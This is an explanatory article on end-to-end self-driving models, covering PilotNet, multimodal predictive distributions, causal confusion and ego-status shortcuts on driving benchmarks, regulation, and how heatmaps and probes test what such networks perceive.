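# Explaining end-to-end driving models and testing what they perceive with predictive uncertainty

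## End-to-end driving models and their predictive distributions

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a steering angle, a speed, or a path for the next few seconds. Engineers typically build one by recording human drivers and training a neural network to reproduce what they did. Most self-driving systems have instead been modular, meaning they pass the data through a chain of separate programs. One detects the objects around the car, another tracks them from frame to frame, a third predicts where they will go, and a planner then picks a path that avoids them.

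Engineers can read the output that each stage of that chain passes to the next, such as a list of boxes labelled "car" or "cyclist" with their positions and speeds. Being able to read these outputs matters most when something goes wrong. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a fatal crash in which the perception component of an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error on to the motion planner. In this case, one can identify which component failed and what it got wrong. The survey *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists this among the main advantages of the modular design.

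Modular systems also lose information when one module passes its output to the next. They commonly reduce every moving object to a three-dimensional box, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out. The box leaves out details such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Training data for a modular system also takes more work to label. *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2023) notes that human annotators must draw a box around each object in every training image of a detector. For labels, an end-to-end model needs only the steering angle, which the car records anyway.

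### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

End-to-end driving models predate the current wave of AI. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced the direction in which a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University should travel. It was already difficult to say what such a network had learned. The network had only 30 hidden units, which is tiny by today's standards, but Pomerleau found that its internal representation differed dramatically when he trained it under different conditions.

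The modern reference point is PilotNet, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Its input is one image from a camera behind the windscreen. The network applies a fixed normalisation step, then five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input and record how strongly each filter responds to each patch. The filters in the first three layers cover 5 × 5 positions and move two at a time, while those in the last two cover 3 × 3 and move one at a time. Three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every number from the previous layer, then lead to the output. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

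*End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) uses a closely related network. Its convolutional layers reduce an image of 200 × 66 pixels to 1,152 numbers, which the fully connected layers reduce further, to ten numbers and finally to one.

PilotNet outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It uses the inverse because r is infinite on a straight line, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. Bojarski and colleagues trained the network on about 72 hours of driving to minimise the squared difference between its output and the driver's steering. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. They also added shifted and rotated images, paired with steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds, because good driving alone would provide no examples of recovery. On a typical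 trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

By 2020 PilotNet produced a path instead of a steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, using one camera. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the richer designs that other groups went on to develop. Conditional imitation learning (2018) added a command such as "turn left" to the input. UniAD (2023) reintroduced detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as parts of one network organised around the final plan. EMMA (2025) takes camera images and text prompts and writes its plan as text. SimLingo (2025) is a vision-language-action model, which combines images and language in one network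 and outputs driving actions. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) is a vision-language foundation model for driving.

Guan and colleagues complain that "end-to-end" has become overloaded. It now covers networks with a good deal of visible internal structure, as long as the training is aimed at the final driving behaviour.

These models carry paying passengers in London, where Uber and the British company Wayve opened rides to the public in early September 2026. Uber's launch announcement (2026) describes the Wayve AI Driver as a system that learns from experience and works without traditional high-definition maps or hand-coded rules, but includes nothing about what the model can recognise. A licensed driver sits in each car, and Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) put the fleet at fewer than 20.

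### Why the network is hard to explain

PilotNet learned its filters only by reducing the error in its steering angle, without any labels for roads. Bojarski and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for a given image. For a picture of an unpaved road, the activations of the first two layers clearly traced the road's outline, while for a picture of a forest they showed mostly noise. The network had therefore learned something about roads. But a person had to look at the pictures and recognize the road, and most of the network's 250,000 parameters can't be interpreted this way. Because training adjusts all the layers together, it is also not possible to say where perception stops and steering begins.

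The steering output shows little about what the network has detected. A turning radius of 200 metres could be a response to the lane markings, the kerb, the car in front or the shadow of a crash barrier. Bojarski and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's engineers ran into this problem before a demonstration in Las Vegas. They had tuned the car with data recorded on the demonstration course during an unusually rainy spell, and it drove worse when the sun came out. Then the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with different lighting and different objects at the edge of the course fixed both problems. The steering had apparently depended on the track's surroundings, which the engineers found out from the car's behaviour.

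The NVIDIA group considers this opacity necessary for performance and argues that a task as complex as driving needs a network too complex for anyone to follow in detail. McAllister and colleagues propose reducing it by having end-to-end systems also produce outputs a person can read, such as depth and labelled image regions. UniAD does something similar. These outputs help with debugging, but they show only that the network can produce them, not that the planned path depends on them.

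### What "the model perceives the cyclist" can mean

That gap is worth spelling out, because people who say that a driving model perceives a cyclist can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the information is *encoded*, that is, that the cyclist's presence can be recovered from the network's activations. A researcher can test this by training a small separate classifier on the activations and checking whether it distinguishes images with a cyclist from images without one.

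Or they may mean that the model *uses* the information, so changing it changes the output. To test this, the researcher removes the cyclist from the image, leaves the rest alone, and compares the steering before and after. A network can pass the test for encoding and fail this one. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained planner may rely too heavily on the car's own motion or on the route signal and underuse the visual evidence. Such a planner could draw a box around the cyclist and still produce the same path with the cyclist removed. If the cyclist does affect the output, the activations must have carried the information somehow, even if a particular classifier fails to find it.

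A weaker and more convenient claim is that the cyclist *shows in the predictive distribution*. A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all possible actions for one input. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it is a curve called the predictive density. Suppose drivers who come up behind a cyclist sometimes pull out and sometimes stay behind. If the density has a separate peak, or mode, for each manoeuvre, something in the image probably produced the second peak. To find out how much of its surroundings a driving model "actually understands", Hoffmann and Klein similarly suggest checking whether each valid steering action has its own mode.

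This method requires neither access to the activations nor edited images, but the evidence it provides is indirect. The peak for pulling out might be a response to a broken centre line that happens to appear alongside cyclists in the training data, rather than to the cyclist. An unchanged density also does not necessarily mean that the network has missed a cyclist, because a cyclist on the far pavement should not affect the steering.

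### The fork

Why ask for a whole distribution when the car can only steer one way at a time? Take a road that forks. Half of the recorded drivers go straight on, at a steering angle of 0°, and half take the exit, at 10°. The image contains no hint of where anyone is heading. If a network outputs the angle *a* for this image, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-0)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 .$$

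The average squared error is smallest at *a* = 5, where it equals 25. Either of the angles that people drove would give 50. Training therefore pulls the network towards 5°, an angle nobody drove, which points the car at whatever separates the two roads. More data of the same kind would only bring the network's output closer to 5°. If 80% of the drivers went straight, the error would be smallest at 2°, which is no better. In general, the average of the drivers' actions given the image minimises squared error, and Hoffmann and Klein accordingly describe the usual output of an end-to-end model as a conditional mean.

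Real networks seem to struggle in such places, although the evidence is thin. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that a PilotNet trained on 54,000 images predicted steering poorly at intersections and sharp turns. The paper suggests the missing navigation data as a possible reason, but sharp turns may also have been rare in the training set. The original PilotNet largely avoided the issue because it was trained only on frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane.

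A sufficiently flexible predictive density can represent the fork properly, with one peak at 0°, another at 10° and almost nothing in between. Minimising squared error amounts to assuming a Gaussian (a bell curve) of the same width for every image, as Hoffmann and Klein explain. Letting the width vary from image to image helps, but a Gaussian still has only one peak. The Gaussian that best fits the fork is centred at 5° with a standard deviation of 5°. Its density is about 0.08 per degree at 5°, which nobody chose, but only about 0.05 at 0° and 10°, the two angles people did choose. The large width shows that the prediction is uncertain, but not that there are two sensible options with a bad one between them.

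When the predictive distribution has two peaks, the system must still commit to one of them to drive. An assessor must also check separately whether the stated probabilities are right (their calibration), because having two peaks does not guarantee this.

### Two kinds of uncertainty at the same fork

Uncertainty about what the next driver will do at the fork can have two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the part that would remain even with unlimited data. If we recorded a million more drivers, the split would still be half and half, and the model could not predict the next driver's choice better than a coin toss. McAllister and colleagues give other examples where the input itself is ambiguous, such as an over-exposed image or a featureless wall.

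Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's input. Conditional imitation learning gives the model a navigation command such as "take the exit", which settles the choice of road but leaves other choices open. Guan and colleagues observe that drivers turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or proceed, even when they know the route.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data and shrinks as more arrives. Suppose half of all drivers take the exit at this fork, but the training set contains only four passages through it. There is a 1 in 16 chance that all four drivers went straight, leaving the model no example of the exit being taken. An estimate of the share of exiting drivers from *n* passages has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*), which is 25 percentage points for four drivers, 5 for a hundred and half a point for ten thousand. The Las Vegas car had this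 kind of uncertainty, and data with other lighting and other banners removed it. McAllister and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, or how close a new situation is to those the model has encountered before.

An even split between two branches of a road can come from data or from ignorance, and the difference is large for a safety judgement. If a model learned the split from ten thousand drives, the road really does offer two options. But a model can also have the two branches as candidates with no record of what drivers do there. If it treats every possible share of exiting drivers as equally likely, its average probability for the exit is also exactly one half. The two models would output the same predictive distribution, so an assessor looking only at its two equal peaks could not tell whether it was based on ten thousand drives or none.

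## Why a safety assessment needs more than driving scores

Developers usually sum up a driving model's performance in a score, such as the share of frames on which its steering comes close to the driver's, or the share of test routes it completes. A high score may not be evidence that the model perceives the road and the traffic. One way to check this is to score a "model" that receives no input.

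### Always driving straight

Hoffmann and Klein's comparison of steering networks included a model that outputs 0°, straight ahead, whatever the camera shows. They tested it and a PilotNet, trained in the usual way to minimise squared error, on 10,472 frames of Californian highway driving with lane changes and erratic steering removed.

| Measure | Always straight | Trained PilotNet |
|---|---|---|
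| Within 5° of the driver's angle | 93.21% | 98.19% |
| Within 2° | 65.12% | 79.61% |
| Within 1° | 52.12% | 52.92% |
| Within 0.5° | 33.08% | 29.26% |
| Mean absolute error (degrees) | 2.16 | 1.42 |
| Mean squared error | 14.61 | 6.43 |

The blind rule is only five percentage points less accurate than the trained network at a tolerance of 5°, and it is more accurate at half a degree. This is probably because the network is trained on squared error, which penalises a miss of 5° a hundred times as heavily as a miss of 0.5°, so getting straight roads exactly right reduces the training error very little. Even the most accurate model that Hoffmann and Klein compared is within half a degree on only 33.55% of frames.

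PilotNet does use the image. Its squared error is less than half that of the blind rule, and it misses by more than 5° on about 190 frames, compared with about 711 for the blind rule. No other fixed angle could match PilotNet's squared error either. The average steering angle in the data is at most 2.16° from zero, the blind rule's mean absolute error, so even the best fixed angle would have a squared error of at least 14.61 − 2.16², or about 9.9. The image is PilotNet's only input, so the rest of the improvement must come from it.

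The table doesn't show what in the image produced the improvement. Lane markings alone might be enough to produce it on a highway where nobody changes lanes, and a network whose activations contain no information about other vehicles could perhaps score just as well.

Scoring frames one at a time also hides the consequences of an error. A highway bend with a radius of two kilometres needs only a few degrees at the steering wheel, so the always-straight rule could count as "within 5°" on every frame of it. At 108 km/h, a car that really went straight on would be two metres off its line after three seconds. Hoffmann and Klein's comparison is an *open-loop* test, which compares predictions with a recorded drive and never uses them to move the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, on a road or in a simulator, so its errors affect where the car goes.

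### Causal confusion

The always-straight rule does well because most of the frames are alike. Trained networks can also pick up cues that predict the driver's actions very accurately but are useless for driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on such images can reproduce the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives the car, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard in the training images forces the network to rely on something else that predicts braking, such as the pedestrian, so it drives better even though it has less information.

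This happens because the driver's previous action affects both what the camera shows now and what the driver does next. The light and the braking therefore occur together in recorded driving, including the recordings that engineers set aside for testing, so the test set doesn't reveal the mistake. The link breaks only when the model controls the car instead of the driver.

Even without a dashboard light, a model can learn to rely on the driver's previous actions. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. A model that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. It is right on 598 of every 600 frames, or 99.7%. If it controlled a car, it would never start braking, because it would only repeat its own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral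 Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as the most frequent form of causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. In the tasks they plotted, networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

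Their driving evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, which compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The network with the history had lower prediction error on held-out driving, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot (the reported spreads are 5.72 and 2.55), and the comparison doesn't show directly that the network was copying past actions. Still, the network that did better on recorded data did worse when driving, as causal confusion predicts.

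Recordings aren't enough to fix the problem either. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, which gives 2ⁿ candidate policies for *n* inputs. To find the right one, they let the candidates act and compare the results, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree.

### Planning from the car's own speed

Something similar turned up on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives and one of the field's main benchmarks. Researchers ask a model for the car's path over the next three seconds, then measure that path's average distance from the one the human drove and how often the car would have hit something. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle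 and a navigation command.

Ego-MLP's paths were on average 0.35 m from the human's. Two well-known camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 m and 0.46 m when they also received data on the car's own motion. Collision rates were similar, at 0.37% for Ego-MLP, 0.33% for VAD and 0.37% for UniAD. Without the own-motion data, VAD's error rose to 1.25 m and UniAD's to 1.03 m. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 m, lower than both. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset, 73.9% of which is straight driving.

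A blind network's good score is evidence about the test, but it doesn't prove that VAD itself ignores its cameras. Li and colleagues therefore gave VAD blank images. Its object detection and mapping scores fell from 45.5 and 47.0 to zero, while its average path error only rose from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they restored the images and halved the speed reading instead, the path error rose to 3.19 m.

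The speed result is less damning than it looks, because a car's speed largely determines where it will be in three seconds, and any sensible planner would go wrong if its speedometer were off by half. The blank images are better evidence, though Li and colleagues' remark that planning remained "largely unaffected" is a bit strong. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Its rate of crossing the kerb also rose, from 2.47% to 3.71%, by a measure the paper introduced because the usual ones hardly penalise leaving the road. Ego-MLP's rate was 2.93%, against 1.59% for UniAD. So the cameras helped the planners stay on the road, but the popular metrics barely reflected this.

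With its cameras on, VAD detected objects and mapped lanes reasonably well, but most of its planned path didn't depend on that information.

### What newer benchmarks have changed

As of 2026, developers of end-to-end models also routinely report closed-loop results, and the cruder shortcuts fail in these tests. Bench2Drive consists of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, each built around a traffic event such as a car cutting in. *iPad* (2025) reports that AD-MLP, a blind network that had done well on nuScenes, completed none of the routes successfully. On another closed-loop benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a success rate of 1% for AD-MLP and 47% for UniAD. AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error on that benchmark, which suggests that recorded drives are more informative when they contain varied and difficult driving.

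Scores on Bench2Drive have climbed quickly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of about 72%, but cautions that the routes are only around 150 metres long and run through towns used in training.

Another response was *NAVSIM* (2024), which starts from a real recorded frame and simulates the planned path for four seconds while the surrounding traffic replays its recorded motion. Its score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A network given only data on the car's own motion scores 66.4 out of 100, far below the camera-based planners, so it seemed that planners could no longer score well from that data alone.

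Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, then found a less obvious one. They took DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, and replaced its view of the scene under test with what its vision network had computed on up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories contain the road layout, the crossings and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but they can't contain the current cars, pedestrians or traffic-light colours. They retrained the planner on memories and compared it with the original and with a version that had neither cameras nor memories. All three received the car's own motion.

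| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes, closed-loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, a planner that can't see any current traffic scores within three points of one that can. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the car's initial motion. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can use the recorded deceleration and only has to keep braking for four seconds. The planner with memories also drives more cautiously where traffic is usually dense. On Bench2Drive, the success rate drops to less than a third. The car starts from a standstill there, so its initial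 motion gives the planner no information, and the routes last much longer.

Closed-loop testing isn't enough by itself. HUGSIM-nuScenes is closed-loop, yet the gap there is small, possibly because its scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. The gap widens when the car has to react to other road users. Even Bench2Drive has weaknesses. The planner with memories completed all five routes in which a car merges from a slip road, because it had learned to slow down there every time. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) makes the more general point that always decelerating is close to optimal in simulators that reward progress and penalise collisions.

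All of this is about the tests. The planner with memories is a separately trained network, so its score shows that NAVSIM doesn't require a model to perceive traffic. The original DrivoR may well perceive it. There is direct evidence, though from only one scene, that some recent models do react to what they see. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports a closed-loop run in which a model slowed down for a stationary vehicle, but drove on towards it when its visual input was removed.

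*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning before it plans. On 273 moments from recorded drives with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's planned paths hit the object. But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the driver didn't need to brake. When Cercola and colleagues placed an obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator, 58.1% of the planned paths hit it.

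A simple classifier could tell from the model's visual activations whether an obstacle was present, with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the planned distance depended far more on the car's recent motion than on the camera images. In a set of unusual real scenes, such as roadworks, removing the motion history changed the plan along the road about twelve times as much as blanking the cameras did. Three years after the nuScenes result, a much larger model still relied on the own-speed shortcut.

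The failure persisted in closed-loop tests, where Cercola and colleagues reconstructed real drives and made the car in front stop. The model had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 of these scenes, and it hit the stopped car in 13. It slowed by about 2 m/s, which was too little. There was no contact in the matching runs where the car in front kept driving. These results cover only one model, and part of the evidence comes from simulated images that may differ from those it was trained on. The reconstructed drives make that difference a less likely explanation for the failure, because no vehicle had to be inserted into them.

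Recorded driving contains few such moments because human drivers avoid them, so a larger set of ordinary recordings would have done little to expose the problem.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Two international standards apply to learned driving models, though neither is a law. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cars that work as designed but are still dangerous, for example because a camera system fails in low sun. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and calls for the developer to show that the hazardous ones leave no unreasonable risk. It covers verification of sensing, planning and actuation separately before verification of the whole system. This suits a modular car better, since an end-to-end model may have no sensing output to verify. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends the approach to machine-learned components and calls for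 a reasoned safety argument, with evidence on training data, testing and monitoring. Both standards leave the choice of evidence largely to the developer, so a study of what the network represents could be part of the argument but isn't required.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must:

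- run an audited safety management system over the vehicle's whole life;
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible;
- demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human;
- monitor and report how it performs after release, and store safety-relevant data in the car.

Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that the evidence of acceptable risk must be "structured". None of these announced duties concerns what a network perceives internally. A manufacturer could include evidence of this in its safety case, and an auditor could presumably ask for it, but the duties emphasize processes and driving performance.

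The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The rules don't cover driver assistance systems, where a human remains responsible. WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave January 2027. On the secretary's timetable, they are not yet in force in October 2026.

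National rules take a similar approach. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard by comparison with careful and competent human drivers. By June 2026, China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard and was putting it through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on China.org.cn. The Chinese standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation and introduces standardised test scenarios.

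### Is good driving enough?

Regulators can reasonably argue for concentrating on behaviour. Driving tests for people assess how they drive, without examining their brains. Similarly, a car that reliably stops for pedestrians protects them whatever its activations look like. Internal evidence can also mislead. Probing Alpamayo-1.5 would have detected obstacles with near-perfect reliability, and the model would still have hit the stopped car. Closed-loop driving exposed this failure, as it did AD-MLP's. Löwens and colleagues therefore recommend better behavioural tests, with longer routes and inserted road users.

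The difficulty is with rare events. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of a fatal crash on each mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Ruling out a rate of *p* fatal crashes per mile with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* miles without a fatal crash, because the chance of driving that far without one would be below 0.05 if the true rate were *p*. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a model is no worse takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 20 cars, about the size of the one in London, would need about 205 years if each car drove 200 miles a day. China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to The Korea Herald, and a single fleet of that size could drive the distance in just over six months at the same daily mileage.

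So the mileage argument isn't hopeless for a large operator. But the count applies to one version of the model and would have to start again after retraining, unless there was reason to think the new version behaves like the old one. It also averages over all conditions. Thick fog makes up only about 0.01% of typical driving in North America (Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*), so the 300 million miles would include about 30,000 in thick fog. Even with no fatal crash in those miles, the same calculation only rules out a fatal crash rate above one per 10,000 miles in fog, which is ten thousand times weaker than the overall result.

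Simulation helps because engineers can stage as many foggy crossings or stopped cars as they like. Li and colleagues note the common objection that simulated images and road users differ from real ones. Engineers also have to think of a hazard before they can simulate it. A model that passes all 44 types of scenario in Bench2Drive has been tested only on situations that the benchmark's designers considered important.

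Evidence about what a model uses could help an assessor judge whether those test results will hold in other scenes. If the assessor knows that the model's braking depends on the obstacle itself, success with a stopped van is a reason to expect success with a fallen tree. If the braking depends mostly on the car's own recent speed, the same success is very little evidence about the tree, and the assessor knows to test scenes where a fast-moving car approaches a stationary obstacle.

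## What heatmaps, probes, scene edits and verbal explanations show

An assessor can't tell from a driving score whether a car brakes because of the obstacle or because it was already slowing down. Researchers have tried to find out by highlighting the pixels that matter, decoding the network's activations, editing the scene, and reading the reasons that newer models write before they act. Some of these methods can show that the model encodes information and others that it uses that information, but all of them have produced results that look more convincing than they are.

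### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, gives every pixel a score for its importance and displays the scores as colours over the camera image. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, describe one for PilotNet that was fast enough to run on the test car's own computer. The steps are:

1. In each convolutional layer, average the activations of all the filters, which leaves one map per layer.
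2. Enlarge the map from the last layer to the size of the map before it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the map from the next layer down, and repeat until it is the size of the camera image.
4. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

Because of the multiplication, a pixel scores highly only if the activations around its position are strong in every layer. The results looked sensible. The map highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a pedestrian crossing line. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the parked cars. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the NVIDIA group believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

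This procedure uses only the convolutional layers, not the fully connected layers that turn their activations into a steering command. Replacing the fully connected layers with a rule that always outputs "straight ahead" would therefore leave the heatmap unchanged. The heatmap shows where activations are strong, but by itself it is not evidence that the highlighted objects affect the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues separately tested whether the highlighted pixels affect steering. They took every pixel above a threshold, expanded the region by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. They also shifted only the background, and then the whole image. For each shift, they recorded the median change in PilotNet's output over 200 images. Moving the highlighted region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole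 image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that PilotNet uses something in the highlighted region, but it doesn't show which object. Lane markings shifted to the left look much like the view from a car that has drifted to the right, so the markings alone could have produced the result. Moving only the construction vehicle would test whether it contributes. The 30-pixel margin may also have made the test easier to pass. PilotNet's input is only 200 × 66 pixels, and at that resolution a single highlighted pixel would grow into a patch 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image.

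Other heatmap methods do start from the output, but they don't necessarily reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and recomputed the heatmaps as they went.

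The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed this test. So did Grad-CAM, which applies a similar idea to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, but it failed the test. Its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training.

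Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, were misleading in a different way. Their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several parts of the network had lost their trained weights, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted these heatmaps as explanations.

Road images make this problem worse. Lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are strong edges, so an edge detector would highlight many of the things a careful driver looks at. A heatmap that looks plausible on a road is therefore weak evidence, and an assessor should ask to see the same heatmap for an untrained copy of the driving network.

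Failing the test does not necessarily discredit a method either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. The results probably differ from those on ordinary photographs because a photograph of one bird, for example, contains little else to highlight. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a real network would look like, so there is no reference to compare heatmaps with.

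### Probes and decoders

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained on the activations of one layer to test whether they encode certain information. The driving network stays unchanged during this training.

Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues used this idea in the CARLA simulator in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). They trained a network to copy an expert driver from camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. They then trained a small second network on the first network's internal features to predict whether a pedestrian or a vehicle posed a hazard, whether a traffic light was red, and the car's angle relative to its lane. A simple controller that received only these four predictions drove better than ordinary end-to-end models. Copying the expert evidently produced features useful for detecting hazards. But the controller acted on the decoded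 predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original network's steering and braking depended on the same information.

Probes can also mislead because they are trained models themselves. A large enough probe might learn the task on its own, with the driving network contributing little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for a language model, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech. As a control, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words.

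| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is very slightly more accurate on the real task, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its high score is poor evidence that the language model encodes grammar.

A driving version of this control could randomly label each junction in a dataset "cyclist" or "no cyclist" and use that label for every frame recorded there. Suppose a probe gets 95% of the real cyclist labels right and 90% of the random ones. It can recognise junctions, so it may score well on the real labels because some junctions usually have cyclists. A smaller probe would help avoid this, as would testing it at junctions that were not in its training data.

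Another useful control is a probe trained on the network's raw input. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed several driving policies for the future positions of nearby vehicles. The probe predicted which of 64 squares around the car, each 12.5 metres wide, a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on the raw input, which left only the improvement due to the policy's training. For a policy that imitated human drivers, this improvement grew with the training set up to about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off.

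These policies receive the positions of other vehicles and a map instead of camera images, so the results concern prediction, not visual perception. For a camera-based model, the raw-input control would be too easy to beat, because a linear probe can extract little information from raw pixels. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a fairer comparison.

The probes also revealed a timing problem. In simulated collisions, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became concentrated only in the last ten time steps, about one second before impact. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would have hidden this.

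Some information is easy to decode from a driving model because the model receives it as an input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that receives the route along with images from one front camera. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the planner's activations as a small number of active features. Groups of these features indicated whether the route went left, right or straight with 98.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the planner can work out the route from the image.

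Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to the features by combining 9,000 images with different routes and motion histories. The route and the car's past motion, without the image, accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14.3% on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The features therefore depend on the image, but much less than on the route and past motion. The exact shares depend on the routes and histories chosen for the comparison.

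The choice of layer to probe also matters, because information present just after the camera image enters the network may be gone by the time the network plans. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore applies probes throughout the network. It cites an earlier comparison of two components that pass visual information to a language model, which found that neither preserved fine spatial detail.

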